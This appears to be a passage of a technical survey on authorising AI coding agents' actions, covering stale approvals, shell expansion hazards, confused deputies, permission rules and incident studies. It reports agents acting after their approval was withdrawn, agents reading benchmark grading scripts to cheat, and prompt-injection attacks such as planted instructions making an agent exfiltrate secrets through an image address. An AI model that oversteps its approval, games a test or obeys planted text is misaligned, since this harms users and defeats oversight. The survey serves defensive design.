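| Premises | The facts behind the approval are current | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependencies | Everything that the effect has to wait for has finished | A second agent has completed its review |
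| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | The ticket, the operation and the new content are the same |
| Eligibility | The route to the effect is still open | Nobody has cancelled this branch of the work |

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose somebody gave approval 3 when the ticket was at version 7 and never withdrew it. The ticket then moved to version 8, and somebody gave approval 4 for that version but later withdrew it. A system that checks each part separately finds a live grant (from approval 3) and a current version number (from approval 4), so it goes ahead, although no live approval covers a change to version 8. Commit-time authorization rejects this mixture. It accepts a second complete justification if the first has lapsed, so one withdrawn approval does not block an action that another person has also approved.

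#### What the receiving system must do

The *sink* is the component that makes the effect permanent, such as a ticket database or a code repository. To meet the condition, the sink has to validate the justification in the same atomic step as the write, and every protected effect has to go through it. Somebody also has to list all the facts that authorisation depends on, because the sink can't check a fact that the policy omits.

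Preventing an approval from changing between the check and the act is harder when one service holds the approvals and another holds the tickets, because the ticket service can't lock a record in the approval service's database. Instead, the approval service issues a reservation for the exact effect, which the ticket service can use only once and only before it expires. If somebody withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the ticket service may still act on the reservation until it expires. A short lifetime limits this risk, but more reservations will expire unused.

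#### What the proofs establish

Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The selection procedure never combines parts of different justifications into a new one. If every write goes through the sink, and the sink checks and writes in one step, every effect it commits has a valid justification when it is committed. A reservation works only once, and only for the effect named in it. When the policy requires a premise, every accepted justification also includes a live approval given for the current version, provided that the services supplying the facts are honest and never reuse an identifier.

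These theorems describe a model of the system and assume its conditions hold. They don't prove that a particular policy lists every relevant fact, or that the services' code matches the model. Santos-Grueiro also gives counterexamples that show why the conditions matter. For instance, acting on an earlier selection after a withdrawal allows an unauthorised effect.

#### What the experiments found

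The fault has occurred in products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 fixed security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which the executed effect went beyond the approval. In five of them, the product still relied on an approval after a change to a script, a symbolic link, a configuration entry, the program that a command name ran, or the policy itself. In the other 12, nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered what the product did. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common the fault is. LangChain, a library for building agents, and the toolkit of the coding agent OpenHands both run approved calls without rechecking the approval or the outside state.

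In the main experiment, five models carried out 18 tasks on local services. Their instructions permitted a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised effect, out of 36 unless stated otherwise. It excludes Claude Fable 5 runs in which the provider refused a request.

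| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Except for Qwen, these models are much newer than GPT-4o. The stronger ones obeyed the rule almost perfectly when they received a notice, but mostly went ahead without one. Some of this was unavoidable, because their ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. But GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 8 of those 14 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. A status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12. Even a model that always checks can lose its approval just after the tool responds.

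An agent can also make its own approval stale. In one test with LangChain, all five models requested two changes to a ticket at once, and the approver accepted both while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval no longer matched the current version. LangChain on its own always made the second change anyway, while a protected sink always rejected it.

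In the main comparisons, the protected sinks let no unauthorised effect through. This mostly confirms that they worked as designed, because the sink and the scoring applied the same rule. In a separate test where approvals did not name the whole effect, the sinks accepted an approval for one effect as permission for another. They refused all six such requests once the approvals named the effect in full. The comparison with weaker checks is more informative. A system that rechecked the approval just before writing still made the change when somebody withdrew the approval between the recheck and the write. A service that compared only version numbers also made the change, because the ticket itself had not changed.

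An agent can sometimes continue its task after a refusal. In a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models lost, without notice, their approval to publish to the live system. In 11 of 12 runs, they responded to the refusal by following their instructions to publish to a test system, for which they had separate approval.

The added delay averaged less than a millisecond on a request that took about 50 milliseconds. Contention was a bigger problem. When sixteen workers held reservations for the same target, the first write changed the target's version and the other fifteen failed. A policy can also tie an approval to too much data. In the LangChain tests, the approval depended on the whole ticket, so the sink refused even when the only change was to a field the agent had never read.

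## How arguments and surroundings change what a call does

A call can have an unexpected effect even if nothing changes between its approval and its execution. The shell may rewrite the arguments before the program receives them, or an option may turn a program that reads into one that deletes. Files and settings may contain instructions that don't appear in the call text. An argument can also disclose information, because looking it up may require contacting someone else's computer.

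### What the shell does before the program starts

The shell splits a command line into words and then makes a series of replacements, called *expansion*. GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions*, from the manual for the widely used shell Bash, gives the order. Slightly simplified, Bash does the following:

1. It writes out alternatives in braces, so file{1,2} becomes file1 file2.
2. It replaces "~" with the path of a home directory, variables with their values, sums with their results, and any command inside a *command substitution* with that command's output.
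3. It splits unquoted results of step 2 into separate words, normally at spaces.
4. It replaces unquoted wildcard patterns with the names of matching files.
5. It removes the quotation marks that the author typed.

The program receives only the resulting words. If a variable holds the folder name "old files" and the model doesn't quote the variable, a deletion program gets two names, "old" and "files". It may then delete two things the user wanted and leave the folder in place.

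If expand(c, σ) is the list of words that the shell produces from call c in state σ, then

eff(c, σ) = run(expand(c, σ), σ).

The state matters twice, once when the shell works out the words and again when the program acts on them. (The formula is slightly simplified, since a command substitution runs a program during expansion and may change σ.) One report that Zhong and colleagues collected involves both uses. After a user interrupted Claude Code, its shell lost track of its working directory. A command to delete everything matching a bare wildcard then ran in the project's main folder instead of a build subfolder, so the wildcard expanded to the names of the project's files.

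#### The Steam deletion bug

In 2015, users of Steam, a program for buying and playing games, found that its Linux version could delete nearly all their files. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, trace the cause to two lines of a shell script. The first worked out where Steam was and stored the answer in a variable, STEAMROOT. The second, 342 lines further on, deleted the contents of that folder to make room for a new version. What happened depended on how somebody had started the script:

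| Step | Started as /opt/steam/update.sh | Started as update.sh |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the last slash and what follows it | /opt/steam | update.sh, which has no slash to drop |
| Change to the folder with that name | Succeeds | Fails, because update.sh is not a folder |
| If that worked, store the folder's path in STEAMROOT | /opt/steam | Nothing, so STEAMROOT is empty |
| Delete whatever matches STEAMROOT followed by /* | The contents of /opt/steam | Everything on the machine that the user may delete |

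PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux* quotes a user who had moved the Steam folder and then lost every file he owned. This included his backups on a 3-terabyte external drive, because the drive was mounted under /media and its files were therefore also "under /".

The script's author had put the variable in quotation marks, which prevents word splitting but doesn't stop the variable from being empty. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) attributes the bug to a misunderstanding of expansion and treats it as a famous example of how poorly people understand the shell. The deletion line is the same in both columns of the table, so reading it more carefully would not have been enough to catch the bug.

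Lazarek and colleagues also ran the faulty script and a repaired one, which deletes only if STEAMROOT is not empty, through ShellCheck, a popular program that looks for suspicious patterns in the text of shell scripts. The 2015 version of ShellCheck gave no relevant warning about either script, and a recent version gave the same warning about both. An earlier paper, *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025), compares two attempted repairs that differ by a single character. The good repair refuses to delete from the root directory and the bad one deletes only from there, but ShellCheck could not distinguish them.

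#### A file named "~"

The kernel treats "~" as an ordinary character, so a file or folder can be named just "~". But according to GNU's *3.5.2 Tilde Expansion*, the Bash shell replaces an unquoted "~" at the start of a word with the value of the variable HOME, or with the user's home directory if HOME is unset.

Zhong and colleagues list a case in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~" without quoting the name and deleted the user's home directory instead. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a similar report from 28 November 2025. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named "~" and was right to try to remove it, but the shell replaced the name with the path of the real home directory.

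This mistake is easier to catch than the Steam bug because the "~" is part of the call text, and anyone who knows the shell's rules can see that it refers to a home directory. In the Steam bug, a reader can't tell from the deletion line whether the variable is empty.

### Options that change the kind of operation

Even if every word reaches the program unchanged, it may be hard to tell from the program's name what it will do. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek et al., 2025) presents a system, also called Caruca, that works out what commands do by running them many times under observation. The paper uses the deletion command rm to explain why this is hard. By default, rm deletes files but not folders, but one option makes it delete a folder and everything inside. A program with n on/off options has up to 2ⁿ combinations, and each may need its own description. For rm alone, Caruca generated 8,749,056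 pairings of a command line with a file-system state, although it normally tries no more than four options at once.

The option changes how much rm deletes, while an argument can change the standard program find from reading to deleting. find searches a folder and everything below it, and normally prints the names of files that pass a test, such as having a name that ends in ".tmp". If the command line includes the delete action, find deletes files instead.

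The position of the action matters too. As GNU warns in its manual, find evaluates the command line as an expression. It goes through the tests and actions from left to right for each file and stops at the first that fails. Suppose that a folder holds cache.tmp and report.txt, and the user wants to delete only the files ending in ".tmp":

| Order on the command line | cache.tmp | report.txt |
|---|---|---|
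| Test the name, then delete | Passes the test, so find deletes it | Fails the test, so find leaves it |
| Delete, then test the name | find deletes it, then tests its name | find deletes it, then tests its name |

In January 2022, a user wrote to a GNU (2022) mailing list to ask why find had deleted everything in the current directory. The user had put the delete action before the name test. Someone who replied considered having find warn that the name test had no effect, but noted that find would still have deleted all the files. A rule that checked only for certain words, regardless of order, would treat this command the same as one with the name test first.

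A careful user might rehearse the deletion by having find print the names first. GNU recommends this, but cautions users to explicitly set the rehearsal to process a folder's contents before the folder itself. The delete action sets that order automatically, and in that order find ignores any instruction to skip a subfolder. If the order isn't set for the rehearsal, a command that skips a subfolder can print fewer names than find later deletes.

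Expansion can add an option that nobody wrote, because an unquoted wildcard may expand to a file name that looks like an option. If the program has an option that deletes files, the contents of a folder can then determine whether it reads or deletes. Anthropic gives this kind of expansion as the reason Claude Code's manual mode asks about unquoted wildcards in otherwise read-only commands whose programs have options that write or run something.

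### Files and settings as unwritten arguments

Many programming commands are short because the details are in the project's files. For example, `npm test` runs whatever command the project's configuration file lists for testing. The file works like an argument, but it isn't in the call text, and the agent may be able to change it. Zhong and colleagues found that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let their built-in tools write anywhere in the project without asking. If the user has also allowed `npm test`, the agent can put a different command in the file and run it under the old permission. The agent might do this without intending harm, since editing the test configuration is a normal part of programming.

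A call's effect can also depend on files that other people wrote. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs cargo build to compile a Rust project that depends on a malicious outside package. The package's build script reads the user's private login key and changes the configuration of the user's shell. Because Claude Code applies the shell's startup file to the agent's commands, a change to that file could also alter later calls unrelated to the build.

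The working directory determines which files a relative path reaches, and it can also determine what code runs. Git, a program that records a project's history, can automatically run scripts called *hooks* that belong to the folder it is working in. Claude Code therefore asks the user before running a command that changes to another folder and then runs git, even if each half would be harmless alone.

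Settings often determine which remote system a call affects. Suppose an agent issues the database command "delete all rows from orders". The program that sends the command takes the database's address from an *environment variable*, a named value that a process passes to the programs it starts. This variable can differ between two terminals even when the command and every file in the project are the same. In one terminal, it holds the address of a test database of invented orders. In the other, which a developer used earlier to repair the live system, it holds the address of the real database.

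Docker's command-line program sends its requests to a background service that may be on another machine. A flag in the command can select a different service, and Claude Code asks the user when an otherwise read-only Docker command has such a flag. An environment variable can make the same selection without appearing in the command's text.

Environment variables can also change how the shell itself behaves. PATH lists the folders where the shell looks for programs, so changing it can make the same command name run a different program. IFS sets the characters at which the shell splits words. Claude Code asks before a command changes either variable. Caruca's descriptions of commands, by contrast, leave out environment variables. Lamprou and colleagues varied the options and the file system but not these variables, so a description that is correct under the settings they used may be wrong under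 others.

### Arguments that disclose

A program reads over a network by sending a request. Whoever runs the computer that receives it can see at least that somebody asked, and sometimes much more. Reading can therefore disclose information, though people often regard it as safe because it changes nothing.

Anthropic's documentation gives an example from Windows, where a path can begin with the name of another computer. Opening a file at such a path makes Windows contact that computer and may send it the user's login credentials. Claude Code therefore asks before running a command with a network path among its arguments, even if the command only reads. The other computer can receive the credentials even if the read fails, for example because the file does not exist.

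A web address can contain data, so loading an image from an address can also send data to a server. In a demonstrated attack on the coding harness Cline, listed by Zhong and colleagues, planted instructions led the agent to read a file of secrets and put them in the address of an image. When Cline displayed the image, it requested that address from the attacker's server, which sent the secrets to the attacker.

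Information can also leave the machine through the result of a call. A command that lists running processes may, with one extra argument, print their environment variables, which often include passwords. The output goes to the model, which usually runs on another company's computers.

Zhong and colleagues analysed the impact of 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, of which 17% were leaks. In 8% of cases the affected user never noticed the harm, and the usual cause was stolen credentials. A policy for calls that can leak data has to cover who receives the argument as well as what the call changes.

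### The confused deputy

Sometimes a program has authority that the person choosing its arguments lacks. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He changed some inessential details and calls it "a nearly true story".

Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, in a directory called SYSX. A user could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a file called STAT in SYSX. Users had no right to write to that directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file there.

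SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because of the compiler's licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Let U be the set of files that the user may write and L the set that the licence covers. The operating system let the compiler write to a file f if

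f ∈ U ∪ L.

The compiler was supposed to rely on L for the statistics and on U alone for debugging output. BILL was in L but not in U. The compiler could not specify to the operating system which authority to use for which file, so Hardy calls it a confused deputy.

#### Repairs that did not work

Hardy considers having the compiler inspect the file name. It couldn't refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing everything in SYSX would block people with a legitimate right to write there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new sensitive file.

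The code for debugging output was correct until Tymshare granted the licence for an unrelated purpose. To foresee this, someone would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file. The operating system's rules were no easier to follow, since by Hardy's last count the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could ask to open the debugging file on the user's authority, so a request for BILL would fail, as it should. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

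An agent's shell commands run with the user's privileges, but their arguments may come from a web page or a project file that somebody else wrote. Zhong and colleagues identified instructions planted in such sources as a cause in 21 of their 290 reports. If the user has permission to delete a file, the operating system lets the agent delete it, whoever suggested the deletion.

#### Passing the authority with the object

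Hardy's solution is the *capability*, a reference that identifies an object and also authorises its holder to use it. Programs cannot make up a capability the way they can make up a file name. The compiler would receive a capability for STAT when Tymshare installed the compiler, and another from the user for the debugging file. It would use the first to write the statistics and the second to write the debugging output. A user without the right to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to pass on, so the compiler would not need to check any names.

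UT Austin's *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, compares a capability to a *file descriptor*, the handle that a Unix program gets when it opens a file. If the user's shell opens the debugging file for the compiler, the operating system checks the user's rights at that point, and the shell then passes the descriptor to the compiler. Later changes to the file's name don't affect which file the descriptor refers to.

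Capabilities would also have limited the Steam disaster if the updater had held one for the Steam folder and had no other authority to delete. An empty variable could not then have made it delete files from the root directory. It could still have deleted saved games inside the Steam folder, because a capability limits what a program can reach but doesn't ensure that the program uses that access sensibly. Likewise, a misplaced delete action would still empty any folder for which find had received full rights. A program allowed to read a secret and contact a server can also send the secret to that server, unless something else restricts the combination.

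Someone also has to decide which capabilities to grant. A language model writes names, so the harness has to turn each name into an object. If the harness uses all of the user's authority to open whatever the model names, then passes a descriptor to the tool, the harness becomes the confused deputy instead of the tool. To avoid that, the harness would have to start from a smaller set of objects that the user has granted for the task, but the user may not know in advance which files the task will need.

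Hardy reports that capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, and that they performed very well. He was a senior architect at Key Logic, which made a capability system, so he had both wide experience of the design and a commercial interest in it. He also warns that some systems added capabilities to the traditional mechanisms and "sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages", and he concludes that capabilities must be the foundation. The usual desktop operating systems are not built on capabilities, so a program that receives a descriptor for one file can generally still open any other file its user may open by giving the path.

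## Rules written over the text of a call

On an ordinary desktop system, a shell command can reach almost anything its user can. Harnesses therefore try to stop harmful commands before they start, when their main evidence is the text of the call. All six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared let users write text rules for shell commands.

### How Claude Code decides about a shell command

In one such system, documented by Anthropic, an allow rule lets a matching call run without asking the user, an ask rule makes the harness ask first, and a deny rule blocks the call. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, even if a later rule is narrower. If a user denies every command of a cloud provider's program, no allow rule can make an exception for the one that lists files. Because the harness enforces the rules, instructions in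 the prompt may influence what the model attempts but can't change what the rules permit.

In a pattern, an asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, and all other characters match literally. For example, `git log *` covers only the command that shows a project's history, while `git *` covers everything git can do, including discarding unsaved work. Anthropic advises users to put the asterisk after the subcommand, the word that determines what the program does.

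Suppose that the user has allowed `npm test *` and the model writes this line:

`timeout 30 npm test && git status > report.txt`

It runs the project's tests for at most 30 seconds and, if they pass, saves a summary of the changed files. In manual mode, Claude Code deals with the line roughly as follows:

1. It parses the line. If it can't parse all of it, or if the line is longer than 10,000 characters, it asks the user.
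2. It splits the line at "&&" into two commands. Each must qualify on its own, so permission to run the tests does not extend to whatever comes after them.
3. It removes `timeout 30`. This is one of a short, fixed list of *wrappers*, programs that run another command. The remainder, `npm test`, matches the allow rule.
4. It finds `git status` on a built-in list of read-only commands, which need no allow rule. Users can't edit the list, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command on it.
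5. It checks report.txt against the user's rules for editing files, because the ">" sign redirects the output into that file. Permission to run a command does not include permission to write its output anywhere.

In Claude Code, an allow rule for `find *` does not cover a find command that deletes files, so the user must still approve it. When matching rules, Claude Code also keeps the names of programs that start other commands inside a prepared development environment. An allow rule that names only such a program would cover any command that followed it, so Anthropic recommends naming the inner command too.

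Allow rules and deny rules read the same line differently, much as they do with symbolic links:

| What the line contains | Allow rule | Deny or ask rule |
|---|---|---|
| Several commands | Every command must qualify | One matching command is enough |
| A variable setting before the command | The harness ignores the setting only if the variable is on a known-safe list | The harness ignores the setting, whatever the variable |

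*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) explains why the two need different readings. To approve a command, a harness has to determine exactly what the shell will do with it. To refuse one, it has to detect anything that might contain the forbidden command. Joshi recommends asking the user about every command the harness can't read exactly, though this means more questions. This is hard to get right, and Crewroom, the harness Joshi built, failed Joshi's own check on this point.

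Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule for a shell command covers the form that the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules about files cover the built-in tools, redirects and the file commands that the harness recognises, but not a script that opens a file itself. For restrictions that must hold regardless of the command's text, Anthropic refers users to the sandbox, whose limits the operating system enforces.

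### How much one approval should cover

When a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the harness has to turn the command into a pattern. Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part of the line that needed approval, up to five, so it can recognise `npm test` later in a different combination. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, reports that OpenCode instead parses the command and consults a dictionary of about 130 entries to decide how broad the lasting approval should be.

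Neither method can determine which future commands the user would accept. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. It wrote a script with commands to check that the file existed, make the change and search for the result. The approval prompt included an option to allow future uses of `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place, without asking the user. Accepting would have permitted such edits to any file. A rule for the exact script would have been little use, since the model was unlikely to write the same script again.

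Agents normally write scripts like this. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shell as their only tool and tested them on two sets of office tasks. The agents joined commands or used other constructs, such as loops and redirects, in 94.3% of shell calls on one set and 96.5% on the other. Many calls in the second set contained whole programs in another language, which a rule about shell commands can match only as a block of text.

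### Many calls with one effect, and one call with many

These difficulties have two separate causes, which a little notation helps to distinguish. Let F be the set of effects that a policy forbids, and let D be the set of call texts that a rule denies. The rule *misses* a case if eff(c, σ) is in F but c is not in D. It *over-blocks* if c is in D but eff(c, σ) is not in F. A rule that never makes either error must satisfy

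c ∈ D if and only if eff(c, σ) ∈ F, for every call c and every state σ.

No D can satisfy this for a call such as "delete everything under ./build", which is acceptable in σ₁ but not in σ₂. This is the policy gap again, and adding more patterns doesn't close it.

When many calls have the same effect, a perfect D may exist, but the author has to find it. A deletion command can remove a file, but so can a build script that clears its output folder or a program that the agent wrote a minute ago. The author could not have listed that last program. Adding programs to D also increases over-blocking, since most programs that can delete a file usually do something else.

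Suppose a user denies `rm *` to protect the artwork in σ₂. The rule stops the agent from removing its own temporary files, which would have been harmless. It does not stop a build command whose script empties the artwork folder before building, so the artwork can be deleted without anyone trying to evade the rule.

### What 290 reports of misuse show

Zhong and colleagues looked for such failures in public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, which left 290 reports. Of these, 205 were issues filed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses and include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and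 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

The researchers first analysed 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions of the causes. An agent then labelled the causes in all 290 reports, which also gave the researchers a check on their first 100. They reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. A report could have several causes.

Failures of the harness contributed to 218 reports, and in 147 of these an existing guardrail failed:

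- In 77 reports, shell commands escaped the rules on built-in tools. A user might have forbidden a built-in tool to read a certain file, for instance, while the shell could still read it.
- In 52 reports, a filter on shell commands judged the command string without regard to its effect.
- In 41 reports, a sandbox was too strict for legitimate work or left too much exposed inside it.

The filters involved are often large. Zhong and colleagues counted the rules that each of the six main harnesses applies to shell commands by default:

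| Harness | Default rules | Lines of code | Patterns that users can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 150 | Not public | Wildcards |
| Codex | 120 | 4,700 | Prefixes |
| OpenCode | 10 | 800 | Wildcards |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | 1,500 | Regular expressions |
| Cursor | None | None | Wildcards, for allow rules only |
| Copilot in VS Code | 122 | 5,600 | Regular expressions, with no ask rules |

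These counts do not rank the products by safety. Cursor has no default filter but normally runs shell commands in a sandbox, while OpenCode has ten rules and no sandbox.

The reports can't show how often text rules fail, either. People write a report when something goes wrong, not when a rule blocks a bad command. The study also doesn't count the sessions in which agents did no harm, so 52 reports out of 290 does not mean that filters fail 18% of the time. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but the difference may reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. Some harm also goes unreported because the victim never notices it. The reports do show that these failures happen in real use, and how they happen. Zhong and colleagues concluded that rules should apply to file paths, whatever command touches them, and built a file system called YoloFS to do this.

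### What text rules do well

Text rules have several advantages. Matching a pattern takes almost no time and needs no second model. A user can read a rule, share it with colleagues and see when somebody changes it. A company can also set rules for Claude Code that its employees can't override. Because the decision depends only on the text, a team can try a rule on last month's commands before an agent runs anything. The harness doesn't have to predict what a program will do, so the theorems about aliasing are not an obstacle.

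Text rules also work better against ordinary mistakes than against attacks. Zhong and colleagues attributed 130 reports to a model choosing the wrong action, far more than to planted instructions. A model that has misunderstood its task will probably still write a command in the usual form, so a rule for that form has a good chance of catching the command. That advantage may shrink after a rule blocks a call, if the model tries to finish the task another way.

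In the January 2026 blog post *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker argues for putting such checks outside the agent. People use agents because agents can find ways around unforeseen obstacles. Prompts that try to restrain the model reduce this flexibility and still guarantee nothing. Brooker therefore wants a "strong, deterministic, exact" layer that leaves the model free to reason and limits only what it can do. If this layer allows one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price, the company knows the most it can lose on each order, whatever a customer or a planted instruction leads the model to attempt.

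The sample rule in the post permits a refund if the caller is the refund agent and the amount is below 500. The layer can apply that rule exactly, but the agent could still refund 400 for a purchase of 20, or refund the same order twice. Preventing this requires the original price and the order's history, which are not in the call. Brooker also notes that the tools must not have unexpected side effects. The compiler in Hardy's story failed that condition when it overwrote the billing records. The layer can guarantee that only permitted calls go through, but what those calls do depends on the tools' makers. Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, and the post presents the company's own product as an example of such a layer.

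### Rules over sequences of calls

A rule can use more facts if it has a record of what the agent has already done. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a policy specifies permitted sequences of tool calls. The policy can require one call before another, offer a choice, allow repetition, or let two subtasks proceed side by side. It can also store the result of one call and use it to check the arguments of the next.

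Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A plain list of permitted tools would have to include the tools for listing transactions and sending money, so a hijacked agent could send any amount to anyone. A Sapien policy can require the agent to list the transactions first. It then permits payments only to senders, and only for amounts, that appear in last week's transactions.

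A model writes a new policy for each task, and ordinary code checks each call against it. The model normally reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, so text planted in an email or a web page can't influence it. Planted text could mislead the model in two cases. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed on a web page, the policy leaves a gap, which the model fills after the agent has fetched the page. A policy can also require a model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

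Such policies address Zhu and Cai's concern that individually acceptable calls can add up to a result that nobody would permit. But they do not capture the whole state. A Sapien policy's decision depends on the call c and the history h of the agent's earlier calls and results. If the agent had changed folder through an earlier call, h would contain that call and the policy could distinguish σ₂ from σ₁, but it could not distinguish σ₄ from σ₁, because another program replaced the folder and h is the same in both.

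Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then asking whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared the policies with a list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task. The table gives the share of attacks that each method ruled out.

| Tasks | Attacks | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
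|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks than AgentDojo, and its attacks misuse tools that the task needs, so a policy that only lists tools can do little to stop them. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on the meaning of the content. For example, an attacker could have the agent put false statements in a report the user had asked for. The tool and the file would both be correct, so a check on them would find nothing wrong.

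Agents using Sapien finished only one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents with no policy. Checking a call in ordinary code took less than a millisecond, but writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per task on the full Toolathlon set. The whole task took 679 seconds on average, compared with 548 without a policy.

We can infer little from these results about agents with an unrestricted shell. Tiffany and colleagues disabled Toolathlon's Python execution tool for every agent and required each Sapien policy to specify which terminal commands it permitted. Their reason was that "policy tightness depends on tool granularity". The arguments of a tool that sends money include the recipient and the amount, but the argument of a tool that runs Python is an entire program, so checking what it will do requires program analysis.

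### What narrow tools solve and what they cost

If an agent has one tool for sending money and no other way to send it, a single rule covers every payment, and there is no need to list many calls with the same effect. If the tool does only what its arguments specify, a rule can also cap the size of each payment exactly. Claude Code's web-fetching tool offers a similar benefit. Anthropic calls shell patterns that try to restrict a download program to certain addresses "fragile". It suggests blocking such programs and letting the agent fetch pages through the built-in tool, whose rules check the name of the site.

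The original objection still partly applies to narrow tools. "Delete everything under ./build" is a call to a narrow tool, and its effect still depends on the state, although the harness can resolve the path first. Other names are more stable. An account number, for example, usually refers to the same account wherever the agent is working, but a valid number may still belong to the wrong customer. For a related reason, Anthropic's rules allow a deny or ask rule for a built-in tool to match a single argument, but not an allow rule, because one acceptable value does not make the whole call safe.

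The benefit also disappears if the agent keeps a shell alongside its narrow tools, as the 77 reports show. Mak and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, measured what agents lose without a shell. They gave the models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks with different sets of tools. The tasks came from TheAgentCompany, which simulates work at a software company, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. In the third arrangement below, the model could write a program to combine the narrow tools, but the program could do nothing else. The scores are percentages, with credit for partly finished tasks.

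| Tasks and model | Narrow tools only | Shell only | Programs over narrow tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9 | 69.4 | 52.9 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3 | 67.1 | 45.1 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1 | 48.5 | 40.1 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 37.8 |

The shell-only agents also used between 19% and 72% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than agents with only narrow tools. Adding narrow tools to the shell did not detectably improve the overall score.

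Combining many steps in one call seems to explain only part of the shell's advantage. Letting agents combine narrow tools in a program closed about a third of the gap for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, and it did not improve scores in the other three comparisons. The choice of tools may explain part of the rest. TheAgentCompany came without narrow tools, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60, but these did not cover everything the shell could do. A fuller set might have done better, though someone would have had to write and maintain the tools and their rules.

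The shell also let agents cheat. During development, some found the answers in the benchmark's public grading scripts, and others read the files that defined their simulated colleagues instead of asking the colleagues questions. Mak and colleagues blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the files before the reported runs.

Narrow tools can make the work itself easier. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, compares two pairs of runs that differed only in the tools available. In one pair, the agent with only a shell made repeated quoting errors, could not read the layout of a database and wrote the wrong values. With narrow tools, it needed two database calls. In the other pair, both runs succeeded, but the shell-only agent spent ten steps recovering from an error caused by an apostrophe in a note, while the agent with a file-writing tool saved the note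 in one call. These two pairs are only illustrations, but they involve the same shell rules that make commands hard to check.

Mak and colleagues recommend giving the agent only a shell if an organisation can isolate whatever the agent runs. If security or compliance rules require a fixed set of tools, they recommend having the agent write programs that call those tools. By their figures, the second option would have lowered scores by 7 to 22 points.

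## Effects declared by the maker of a tool

A text rule matches a tool's name and arguments, which don't reliably show what the tool does. The tool's maker knows more, and can publish a description of the tool's effects for the harness to use. A rule such as "Ask before any call that deletes data" then covers every tool whose maker has declared that it deletes data, including tools that did not exist when the user wrote the rule.

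### Two ancestors

In automated planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. STRIPS, a planning system that Fikes and Nilsson described in 1971, represents an action by the conditions it needs beforehand and the effects it has afterwards. If A is the set of facts that hold before the action, the facts that hold after it are

A′ = (A \ Del) ∪ Add,

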